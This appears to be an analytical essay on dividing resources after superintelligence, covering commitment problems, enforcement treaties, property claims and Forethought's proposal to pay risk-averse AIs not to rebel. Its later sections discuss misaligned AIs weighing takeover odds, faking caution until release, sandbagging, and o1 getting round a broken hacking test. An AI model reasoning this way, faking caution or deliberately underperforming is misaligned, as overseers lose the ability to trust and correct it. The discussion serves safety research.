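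Members of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, earned returns on the capital they put in and had free access to its inventions and technical data, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that they lacked the technology and negotiated terms for joining instead. Because they could not compete, their choice is weak evidence of whether a share would satisfy a country that could. The Soviet Union was able to compete and set up its own system in 1971, although that system remained small.

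Sharing technology is riskier than sharing wealth, because the recipient can use it to race. *Plan A* proposes a deal between the United States and China under which all AI research would be public and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two countries' shared fear of disaster doesn't determine which of them keeps the technological lead. In his view, access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up are among the concessions most likely to make the deal fail.

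Formal models reach different conclusions about how sharing affects a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when everyone's skill is public, halving the leader's advantage without reducing enmity also halves the leader's safety level. In Gan's model, companies that publish every advance at once slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead and each company's research endangers itself as much as the others. The effect of sharing depends on whether a private lead is still possible. Publishing most research but keeping the latest results secret could bring rivals level while leaving them a private lead to race for, which may be more dangerous than either full secrecy or full openness.

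A guaranteed share also changes what people outside the race want. Suppose someone values their present life at 20 and expects life after superintelligence to be worth 80 with a guaranteed share but only 20 without one. If building superintelligence carries a 25 per cent risk of death, its expected value to them without the guarantee is 15, so they would oppose it. With the guarantee, the expected value is 60, and they should support building it at any risk below 75 per cent. A guarantee that reduces the contenders' incentive to race could therefore also remove some of the public opposition that holds them back.

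Whether these recipients would also want to hurry depends on how long they can wait. If their share is safe, a delay that lowers the risk from 25 to 20 per cent raises its value from 60 to 64, but somebody who dies during the delay gets nothing. Around 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, so lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 69 months, as in Gan's model, would reduce an average person's chance of living to see the result by roughly 3 percentage points. The delay would be well worth that if it reduced the risk from 75 to 6 per cent, but not if the risk was only 2 per cent to begin with. Old and seriously ill people would be much more likely to die during the same delay, and a guarantee of centuries of healthy life would give them a strong reason to oppose the delay.

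### Grabbing a claim before the division

An agreement might end one race and start another over the size of each party's share. The forecasters warn in the space-governance supplement to *AI 2040* that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the crucial period competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic of the scenario's epilogue replies that tradable claims to galaxies create the same problem, because people who expect present wealth to become permanent have reason to take reckless bets and oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains.

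Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled how expecting transformative AI could affect an economy years before it arrives. In the model, AI eventually replaces all human labour, and each household's wealth at that point may determine how much AI labour it controls. If every household will get the same amount regardless of wealth, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3 per cent. If the amount is proportional to wealth, the rate starts at 10 or 16 per cent, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival people believe. Households begin by saving about 80 per cent of the economy's output. Because they are identical, none gets ahead, and all would be better off if they could agree to save less.

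Maresca calls the savings figures extreme and expects real-world obstacles to moderate them. The pattern may be more reliable than the size of the effect. Most of the rise in interest rates comes from moving from equal to proportional division, and rules that favour the rich much more strongly add only one or two percentage points. Even a division in proportion to wealth would therefore keep most of the incentive to grab resources.

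The incentive to race exists only while people can still change the size of their claim. Dividing resources according to wealth on a past date would remove it, even if the result were unfair. An equal division also needs a rule about who counts as a claimant and from what date, because people could otherwise create new claimants by having many children or copying digital minds.

People who agree with *on owning galaxies* that today's property claims will not survive superintelligence have little reason to save up for a galaxy. They may have more reason to seek control of the AI systems, since whoever controls them would decide what replaces property.

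## Whether the winner would keep the bargain

An agreement to share resources after superintelligence would insure each contender against losing. A household pays for fire insurance before it knows whether its house will burn down, but the winner would hand over part of the prize only after winning, when it no longer needs the insurance. If it has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can force it to do so. Every contender may therefore want an agreement beforehand but expect the winner to break it, which can stop them from signing.

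### What the winner gains by breaking its word

With logarithmic utility, a winner who breaks a promise gains the natural logarithm of the factor by which its holdings grow, whatever the size of the prize. Breaking an agreement to split the prize evenly with one rival doubles the winner's holdings, for a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Breaking an agreement to divide it equally among ten billion people multiplies the winner's holdings by ten billion, for a gain of about 23. Refusing to provide a guaranteed minimum that takes 1 per cent of the prize adds only about 0.01.

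A winner who is not completely secure has to weigh the gain from betrayal against the risk that it fails. Suppose the prize is 10³⁰ times the fallback, and a failed betrayal leaves the winner with only the fallback. Under logarithmic utility, a winner who takes everything instead of keeping an even split gains 0.69 units of utility, but one who tries and fails loses about 68, so even a small risk of failure outweighs the gain. The table gives the lowest probability of failure that would deter the winner.

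| What the winner promised | Gamma 0 | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A floor costing 1% of the prize | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00015 | 10⁻³² |
| Half of the prize to one rival | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Equal shares for ten billion people | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99999 | 0.33 | 10⁻²⁰ |

People with a high gamma want insurance because the first resources they own matter far more to them than the last. For the same reason, a winner with a high gamma loses very little by giving some of the last resources away. The contenders who most want a sharing agreement are therefore also the easiest to hold to it.

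A winner who cared only about resources and faced no danger would break even the promise of a floor, because keeping it would use up some of those resources. An equally safe winner would provide the floor if keeping its word mattered to it as much as 1 per cent of its fortune. It would honour equal shares only if keeping its word mattered as much as nearly everything it owned.

### Why future dealings may not protect the bargain

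People often keep promises to those they will deal with again, because a betrayal today costs them cooperation tomorrow. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth *C* a year to each party, that breaking it is worth *T* in the year of the betrayal, and that the conflict which follows is worth *F* a year. If a year's delay multiplies the value of anything by *δ*, a party should keep the agreement when

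*δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − F)*.

Two powers that divide 10,000 units every year can easily meet this condition if their utility is the base-10 logarithm of what they receive. Half the units are then worth 3.7 and all of them are worth 4. If a betrayal leads to an even contest for everything in each later year, each of those years is worth 2 on average. Each power should then keep the agreement as long as it values next year at least 15 per cent as much as this one. If their utility is linear, the even contest gives each power 5,000 units on average, the same as the agreement. Unless fighting causes losses, the contest doesn't punish betrayal, and the powers have no reason to keep the agreement however patient they are.

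The calculation assumes that the victim of a betrayal can retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. No amount of future contact helps, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

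A decisive strategic advantage would put its holder in the gunslinger's position. Let *q* be the chance that a betrayal is decisive, meaning that the traitor takes all 10,000 units every year from then on. The two powers with logarithmic utility should now keep their agreement only if *δ*(1 − *q*) is at least 0.15. Even a perfectly patient power should break it if *q* exceeds 0.85. If *q* is 1, patience makes no difference, because the traitor's gain lasts as long as the cooperation would have.

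The chance of a decisive betrayal depends partly on how much striking first helps. Suppose that a war between two risk-neutral states would inflict losses on each worth 15 per cent of what they are fighting over. If the first to attack has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each state needs at least 45 per cent to stay at peace, and many divisions satisfy both. If the first to attack has a 90 per cent chance, each needs at least 75 per cent, so no division satisfies both. Both states would still rather accept an even split than fight after losing the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to wait.

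Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer ways to divide what is in dispute that both sides can trust. This evidence is less reassuring about superintelligence, since years of peace with old weapons would show little about a new one.

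### Why a rival might attack before anyone has won

If a leading power cannot make a believable promise to share, its rivals may decide to stop it while they still can. Suppose two states are evenly matched today, but next year one will have a 90 per cent chance of winning any war. Control of everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and each year's delay reduces value by 10 per cent, so control for ever is worth 10. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 5 minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state can give it everything this year but cannot commit to moderate demands afterwards, so the declining state can expect less than 2 in total. In Fearon's model, the declining state should attack unless the war would cost it 4 or more.

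The declining state in this example attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept from a stronger neighbour, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon finds this motive among German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this motive alone was enough to start the war.

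The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no treaty could restrain it. Other countries would much prefer a share of the resulting wealth to the risk of nuclear war, but only if they could rely on getting it. As possible safeguards, the essay suggests lie detectors for leaders who sign treaties and AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others.

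Lie detectors would address only part of the problem. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks even though the two states know each other's motives perfectly. A president could pass a lie detector test on the day of signing, then change their mind after winning or lose office to somebody who never signed. An AI system that refused to take part in a betrayal would be more useful, because it could make betrayal impossible, provided that the winner could not retrain or replace it.

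The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces three apparently different causes of war (preventive attacks, first strikes, and disputes over things that would strengthen whoever got them) to large, rapid changes in the distribution of power. When power shifts gradually, the parties can adjust their bargain in small steps, none of them worth a war. A rising state can also slow the shift by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A leading AI power could similarly give its rival computing power as well as a promise of future income, because the rival could use the computing power to defend its share.

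### Forethought's proposals for enforcement

Forethought's proposal for balanced growth would replace one huge bargain with many small ones. The two powers would agree to expand in proportion, so that neither could ever take everything, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. This works only if they can observe each other's strength, if no single violation is decisive, and if both care enough about the future. Under the SALT and START treaties, each side used satellites and inspections to monitor the other's nuclear arsenal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Similarly, each AI power might leave its most advanced systems open to being disabled by the other.

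Cheating could be harder to detect with AI than with missiles, because a power may be able to accumulate the key technologies in secret. Rapid growth also leaves less time to notice. Suppose one side secretly doubles its capabilities twice as often as agreed, and the other discovers this after six months. If the agreed rate is one doubling a year, the cheat is 41 per cent ahead by then. If it is one doubling a month, the cheat is 64 times as strong. Inspections that would preserve the balance in the first case would come far too late in the second. The balance may also be expensive to maintain. Powell points out that states sometimes prefer a war to paying for deterrence for ever, and two powers that expected to coexist for millions of years would have to pay for it all that time.

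Renegotiating in stages would limit how much the parties have to settle at once. A first treaty might cover only the resources they could use within 20 years, and commit them to negotiate over the rest later. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. That treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be. A short treaty also protects governments that do not yet trust the AI systems advising them, or that expect their own values to change.

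As the deadline approached, both sides would have a reason to race for a stronger position, and the treaty could collapse before it expired. A power that had pulled ahead by then could also demand better terms. Staging is therefore better suited to uncertainty about how valuable the resources are than to uncertainty about who will be strongest, which is the uncertainty the insurance is meant to cover.

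A power might also use AI systems to bind itself to an agreement. Each side could authorize a system to punish violations even if its leaders would no longer want to once a violation had occurred. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet mechanism for ensuring nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could answer a small violation with a small response. In another version, each side installs a system that damages that side's own assets if it breaks the agreement.

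The damage this second kind of system must threaten depends on what its owner has promised. To deter a winner from cancelling an even split, a perfectly reliable system would have to threaten to destroy more than half of what the winner would hold after cancelling. It would have to threaten just over 1 per cent to protect a floor costing 1 per cent, and all but a ten-billionth to protect equal shares. If the system worked only half the time and the winner had logarithmic utility, it would have to threaten three-quarters of the winner's holdings to protect the even split, but 2 per cent would still be enough to protect the floor.

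Each side would have to convince the other that its system worked as described. Inspectors might miss a hidden switch in the system they were shown, or a second military force that it did not control. A power that intended to cheat would have good reason to build a convincing imitation. Forethought accepts that self-commitment only shifts the problem of observation from what the other side is building to what its AI will really do.

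Its most ambitious proposal is for the two powers to jointly build an impartial military force, strong enough to defeat either of them and controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the treaty. Whoever captured a human world police force could rule everyone else. Forethought hopes that two governments that distrust each other could instead design an AI force that nobody could tamper with and that both could easily verify. Nobody has yet built anything that meets this description. Until the force is stronger than either power, the one that is ahead can also abandon the project and keep its lead.

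A slower approach is to merge functions that the two powers perform separately, so that each comes to depend on the other. European states did this with trade policy, competition law and, in many cases, currency, partly to make another war unthinkable. The Forethought paper also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly, which would leave neither with a private lead. The paper's author is "fairly unsure" that a treaty of this kind is possible, but more hopeful than not, and suggests combining several mechanisms. Leaders may also find all of these mechanisms too strange to trust with the fate of their countries.

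### An enforcer in every colony

Distance makes enforcement harder still once the parties spread through space. If someone on Earth made a deal with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy and the partner cheated, the news might take two million years to arrive, and the honest party would have kept its side of the deal all that time. Forethought's August 2026 essay on the problem therefore proposes enforcing deals locally, with a superintelligent "nightwatchman" aboard every probe leaving the solar system. The essay credits this idea to the space-governance supplement to *AI 2040*.

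The nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage within its own colony. It would watch new industry and new AI systems for anything that might overpower it, and it would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Its narrow task would be to protect property, prevent wasteful races for territory, and stop anyone from destroying the universe or causing suffering on a vast scale. People in different colonies could also ask it to enforce their contracts, but they would otherwise govern themselves.

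The proposal would fix some rules for an extremely long time, and the essay recommends long reflection before anyone chooses them. Using the same design everywhere would also mean that one flaw could affect every colony. If each design had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, 100 independent designs would almost certainly not all fail, but the chance that at least one was flawed would rise to 9.5 per cent. Using different designs could therefore be worse if a single rogue colony could destroy the rest. The nightwatchmen would also need extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site. Forethought's authors say they would probably oppose their own plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stay within their limits.

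Nightwatchmen could preserve an existing bargain over millions of light years, but somebody would first have to control every launch from the solar system and decide what rules the probes should carry. If a single winner had that control and had already broken its promises, the nightwatchmen would enforce its ownership of everything.

### What leverage ordinary people would keep

Ordinary people cannot build a military force to make a superpower keep its promises. In the past they have had other leverage over rulers, who needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. The history of voting rights shows how such leverage can produce a lasting commitment.

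Most Western societies extended the vote during the nineteenth century, and unprecedented redistribution followed. The elite could have tried to keep its power by buying off the poor. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite gave up power because payments at the time did not guarantee future ones. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by the same economists, stresses that the danger of revolution is often temporary, so the poor have good reason to doubt what a frightened elite promises.

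Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten, and a successful revolution would bring them 3 units in every later year. The elite can pay them at most 10 units in a year when they pose this threat. If the elite keeps its power, it has no reason to pay in the other nine years, so the poor can expect a long-run average of 1 unit a year, and they should revolt. If they gain the right to vote and use it to tax the elite by 3 units every year, they no longer need to revolt. Powell treats this as another case of his general mechanism, in which a bargain fails because power is about to shift quickly, here from the poor back to the elite.

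Historical evidence gives this account some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, though this sequence does not prove that fear was the cause. University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds the qualification that, according to later research, states lacked the administrative capacity for redistributive taxation before they extended the vote. Elites may deliberately avoid creating that capacity because others could use it against them. A promise to share the proceeds of AI would be similarly weak if nobody had built the means to collect and distribute them before the winner took control.

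Governments and markets serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that as AI takes over these roles, people could lose their influence step by step, without a coup or a sudden takeover by machines.

The two accounts suggest different answers about whether the vote would survive automation. For Acemoglu and Robinson, the vote is valuable because it continues to bind the elite after the danger of revolution has passed. For Kulveit, voting works partly because the state depends on its citizens, so the vote could lose its force when that dependence ends. History does not settle the matter, because elites that respected the vote in quiet years knew that people could strike or revolt again later, whereas a ruler with automated factories, police and soldiers might never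 have to fear either again.

Scott Alexander discusses the same worry in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to an essay arguing that AI would make present inequalities permanent. He accepts that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for countries to serve their citizens. But he thinks democratic governments are fairly likely to keep control, because they will have many chances to regulate AI before it becomes that powerful. If several companies hold advanced AI, he argues, assembling a winning coalition against the government may be as hard as it is today. He adds that voters who now reject wealth taxes to protect economic growth might accept them if the alternative were rule by immortal billionaires.

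This hope depends on whom the machines obey. Alexander suggests that the White House could ask AI companies to instruct their models to follow the government rather than the company if the two conflict. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who needs them has to take that into account. Automated forces could protect voters better than human ones if they reliably followed the law, but voters would have nothing to bargain with if those forces reliably followed one person. Ordinary people therefore have more to gain from using their present influence to settle who commands these systems than from asking for payments that a future ruler could stop.

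People might also keep some leverage by being able to leave. Alexander imagines billionaires ruling separate colony worlds and competing to attract settlers with better living conditions. With about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, there would be plenty of room for this. But competition would help settlers only if the owners wanted human company or subjects, and Alexander raises the possibility that they would fill their worlds with their own descendants instead.

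### Whether a claim to a galaxy would survive

Simon Lermen's *on owning galaxies*, published in January 2026, attacks the assumption that today's shareholders will be able to exchange their stakes in AI companies for pieces of the universe. Property, he argues, always depends on somebody's power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. If the head of an AI company had a superintelligence that obeyed him personally, he would be unlikely to step down just because the board showed him a document requiring it. By the same reasoning, a treaty promising everybody a share would be unlikely to bind him.

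Lermen does not expect competition among AI systems to help humans. The systems might respect one another's property because fighting would leave them worse off, but humans would not be parties to their agreements. He also does not think that a benevolent superintelligence would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. That is a greater threat to shareholders than to the sharing of resources, because such an AI might disregard who owned shares and still give everyone a generous portion.

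Alexander, whom Lermen had tentatively listed among the people he was criticising, replied that property claims could survive if AI continues to be trained as it is now. Companies train their models to follow a written specification, or "spec", for how to behave. A company head who wanted personal control would have to replace the safety researchers with loyal and highly competent substitutes, retrain every important model over months, and prevent anyone from alerting the government. He would also need a lead large enough to defeat every other company and country. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get his staff to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes.

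Other readers thought this too optimistic. One pointed out that Stalin took control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing people loyal to himself, which a chief executive can also do. The same reader objected that current models do not reliably follow their specifications, since they cheat on programming tasks. Alexander agreed that current alignment is imperfect, but said that if humanity survives, one reason may be that companies have learned to make AI follow such instructions properly. Another reader asked what would stop a whole company from turning its AI against the rest of the world, which would not require its leader to deceive his colleagues. Alexander's argument suggests that a personal coup would be difficult, but it applies less to a group that can write the instructions together.

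Guive Assadi gives a more general defence of property in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because if it becomes normal, everyone has to fear being next. If there are several powerful owners, this gives them a reason to respect even a weak person's claim, as long as the same rules protect their own. The argument doesn't apply to a single winner with nobody left to fear. It would also fail if the powerful could clearly separate their own claims from everyone else's, as Lermen expects AI systems to do.

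Lermen asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that can either keep the universe or hand it over to humans. A human winner would face an easier choice under an agreement that promised everyone only a minimum share, because they could honour it and keep 99 per cent. The shareholders in Lermen's essay expect far more. Their claims would take most of the universe away from whoever controlled the AI, so those claims would need much stronger enforcement than a minimum share would.

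## Whether the argument applies to AI systems

The self-interested case for sharing works best for contenders whose wants can be satisfied, and an AI system with its own goals may not have such wants. Its training would largely determine how quickly extra resources lost value to it. If developers could make that value fall fast enough, an AI with some chance of seizing power might accept a small share of resources instead of trying to take over.

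### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends that AI companies try to do this. Its example is a misaligned AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI pursues that goal openly, its developers will retrain it or shut it down, so it loses nothing if it rebels and fails. Paying it wages that it is allowed to spend on paperclips would give it something to lose.

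The share of the universe that humans would have to offer an AI for its cooperation depends on the chance that a rebellion would succeed, *p*, and the chance that humans would keep their promise, *q*. Suppose the AI ends up with nothing if the rebellion fails or the humans cheat. An AI with linear values should then cooperate only if it is offered more than *p/q* of the universe. If a rebellion had an even chance of success and the AI fully trusted the humans, it would demand more than half.

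Forethought therefore suggests training AIs towards a utility function that levels off:

*u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)*,

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how fast the value of money falls. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. With an *α* of 0.01, the AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, which it values at about $38. Its gamma is *α* times its wealth, so it rises from 1 at $100 to 100 at $10,000. Since utility can never exceed 1, owning the universe is hardly better for this AI than owning $1,000. It should cooperate for any payment above

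*(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))*,

provided that *q* is greater than *p*. The table compares this AI with two others. For the AI with a gamma of 1, the universe is worth 10²⁰ times what a failed rebel would keep.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Price for linear values | Price for a gamma of 1 | Price for Forethought's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% of the universe | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it | $12 |
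| 50% | 90% | 56% | 10⁻⁹ | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | 41% | $394 |
| 90% | 80% | no price | no price | no price |

If the AI discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly in case developers have misjudged the AI and partly because AIs might have moral claims.

A preference for the sure $40 is weak evidence that an AI would accept so little. An AI with a gamma of 0.5 and no savings would also take the $40, but at the odds in the second row it would demand 31 per cent of the universe. The amount an AI would demand depends on how it values enormous prizes. An AI with an *α* of 0.000001 is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, but it would give up an even chance of the universe for a 51 per cent chance of $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Too much risk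 aversion causes a different problem, because an AI with an *α* above about 0.07 would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394.

### A payer worth trusting and a rebellion that could fail

In the third row of the table, the AI with a gamma of 1 demands 41 per cent of the universe because it doubts that humans will pay. Its doubt is reasonable, because people control nearly all the information an AI sees, and developers and users are likely to make false offers. Forethought wants companies to start paying AIs now, in training and in ordinary use, so that later systems can find a long record of kept promises. A charitable trust could hold the money, or the law could let AIs own property and make contracts.

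Small wages make it easier for an AI to trust that humans will pay, because humans would save almost nothing by withholding them. Such wages also protect against bribery. If an AI believes there is a 51 per cent chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50 per cent chance that an outsider will pay, then no offer, even of the whole universe, would let the outsider win it over.

Payment won't stop an AI from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought concedes this about extremely powerful systems but sees more promise in paying the weaker ones that come first, including the same system earlier in its training. A weaker AI has to consider that an apparent chance to rebel may be a test. Developers could pay it to do safety research that would help them align its successors. They could also give it money with few conditions and learn what it wants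 from what it buys.

There is a case for wanting early AIs to gamble rather than be cautious. If a weak system tried to take over and failed, people would have a warning before stronger systems arrived, whereas a cautious system might wait for a better chance. But an AI would try only if it had some chance of success, so people would have to accept the risk that it would succeed. A failed attempt might also look like an ordinary malfunction.

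### Whether a cautious AI would be useful

An AI that turned down most gambles would be a poor investment manager if it treated its employer's money as it treated its own. Forethought answers that hedge funds already solve this problem with human traders, who are cautious with their own wealth, by designing bonuses that reward them for taking worthwhile risks with the fund's money. A rich AI also wouldn't necessarily work less hard. A flattening utility curve describes only which gambles an agent prefers. People slow down as they grow rich because they dislike effort, and developers might be able to avoid building that dislike into an AI.

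Payment might get better work out of a misaligned AI, which could otherwise underperform on purpose when good work would lower its chances of rebelling. Suppose that solving a safety problem would lower those chances from 50 to 49 per cent. An AI with linear values would want nearly 2 per cent of the universe for the solution, while Forethought's example AI would want $1.99. When people cannot yet judge the work, they could promise to pay once they can. If the AI expects to wait five years and is only 51 per cent sure of being paid, a promise of $633 would be enough to replace the $394.

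Risk aversion could be dangerous in an AI that cared directly about the state of the world. An AI that wanted only to maximise human welfare might disobey an order that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse future. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and prefers combining it with obedience to instructions within fixed limits.

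### Teaching caution

Some of the training methods that Forethought outlines use existing techniques. Developers could describe the AI as risk averse in the document that sets out its intended character, train it on other texts that describe AIs this way, or reward cautious answers to hypothetical questions. More ambitiously, they could let it choose between real prizes, such as a sure $4 or a 50% chance of $10, and spend whatever it wins. They could also train risk aversion on any scored task by converting scores into payments with a suitable formula. If scores run from 0 to just below 1, paying −100 ln(1 − score) dollars gives $69 for a score of 0.5 and $461 for 0.99. An AI with an *α* of 0.01 would then gain utility in proportion to its score.

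Present models already show some caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of a small gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk, and roughly 15 per cent when the average payoff was $10 million. Two smaller open models were close to risk neutral for gambles of every size. Forethought has much stronger risk aversion in mind. Its example AI would take a sure $70 over an even chance of $20 million.

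Training can make a language model much more cautious, but not yet reliably so. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of these cases before training, and afterwards in about 70 per cent with the two best methods and 39 per cent with the worst. A system with an independent 70 per cent chance of choosing safely on each of ten occasions would choose safely on all ten less than 3 per cent of the time.

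Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried teaching a general disposition instead of worked examples. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to act as if the description were always in front of them. When the questions took a different form, the best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained by the older methods. On two Gemma models, the older methods did at least as well. The training hardly changed general ability, but it unintentionally made all four models favour immediate rewards more.

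### Whether the caution would last

These models are all far too weak to take over the world, and a much more capable system might not keep the caution it had learned on small sums. Developers cannot test this by offering it a real chance of world domination. The proposal may also assume too much control over the system. If developers could reliably give a superintelligence a chosen attitude to risk, they could perhaps also give it harmless goals, and then they would not need to offer it resources in return for not taking over.

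Forethought accepts that risk aversion learned in training might not carry over to a real opportunity to seize power, and notes that every alignment method faces the same problem. It argues that caution should still be easier to instil than good goals. Trainers can calculate the right answer to a gamble, but they may be unable to tell whether an AI that wrote millions of lines of code followed their instructions. They also don't need to be as precise, because very different degrees of risk aversion would work, and the AI could want paperclips or anything else as long as its desire for them levels off.

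AI systems may also learn caution quickly. Forethought cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. Speed matters because the training has to work before an AI both has ambitious goals and understands that it is being trained. Such an AI could fake caution until its release, and Forethought agrees that the training would probably fail on it. The reply is a good reason to try the training, but no assurance that it would hold when it mattered most.

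A clever AI might also decide that it is foolish to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Forethought thinks these preferences would survive reflection because they are consistent, even if they look odd. Many cautious agents will refuse a single favourable gamble but accept a long series of similar ones, since the wins and losses tend to even out. Thousands of copies of such an AI might therefore all agree to gamble. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that refuses each of several independent gambles will also refuse the whole set.

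### When the AI has already won

Paying an AI gives it no reason for restraint once it can take everything without risk. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) rejects some people's hope that it would still leave humanity alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors, and leaving a gap to keep Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do so.

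This conclusion holds even if the value of additional resources falls rapidly, just as that fall would not make a secure human winner keep a promise they cared nothing about. With logarithmic utility, an AI that already had the rest of the Sun's light would gain only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility by taking Earth's portion, but that is still a gain. Abundance means the AI would give up very little by sharing, but it would need some other reason to share at all.

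An AI content with a few gigawatts would not want Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such an AI, because they are trying to build systems that persist with hard problems. He cites a hacking test in which the target software failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 found a way to launch it and read out the answer. An easygoing AI might also build a successor that was not easygoing, if that were the easiest way to get something done. Forethought's proposal requires an AI that works tirelessly but is soon satisfied with the resources it has, and Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to think this combination would be hard to preserve.

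Another argument that humans could survive relies on trade. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, its work falls from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's falls from 50 to 45.

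The calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist and keep its land, so it doesn't show whether Freedonia would do better by taking that land. Suppose a superintelligence could use the sunlight that supports a human town to produce 1,000 units of something it wants, while the town could produce 10 units to sell. The AI would gain at most 10 units through trade but 1,000 through conquest. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many owners no longer found the work worth the price of the hay.

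A commenter under the essay objects that conquest has drawbacks too. People fight back, an AI that attacks them may frighten other AIs, and it could find the raw materials elsewhere. Like Guive Assadi's defence of property, the objection is strongest while several powers remain. It is much weaker if an AI could win before anyone noticed, as Yudkowsky expects.

### Why a winner might still spare something

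Other commenters suggest that the AI may care slightly about humans, citing arguments by the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, and note that Arnault has given large sums to charity. With logarithmic utility, an AI would leave Earth its light if it valued humanity's survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. Yudkowsky can accept this, since his point is that the outcome would depend on whether the AI cared and very little on the size of its fortune. A billionaire who gives to charity still chooses his causes, and at $77 each Arnault could pay for only about 2.2 billion of them. Humans would have a better claim than a random cause if the AI cared about those who already exist or those who created it.

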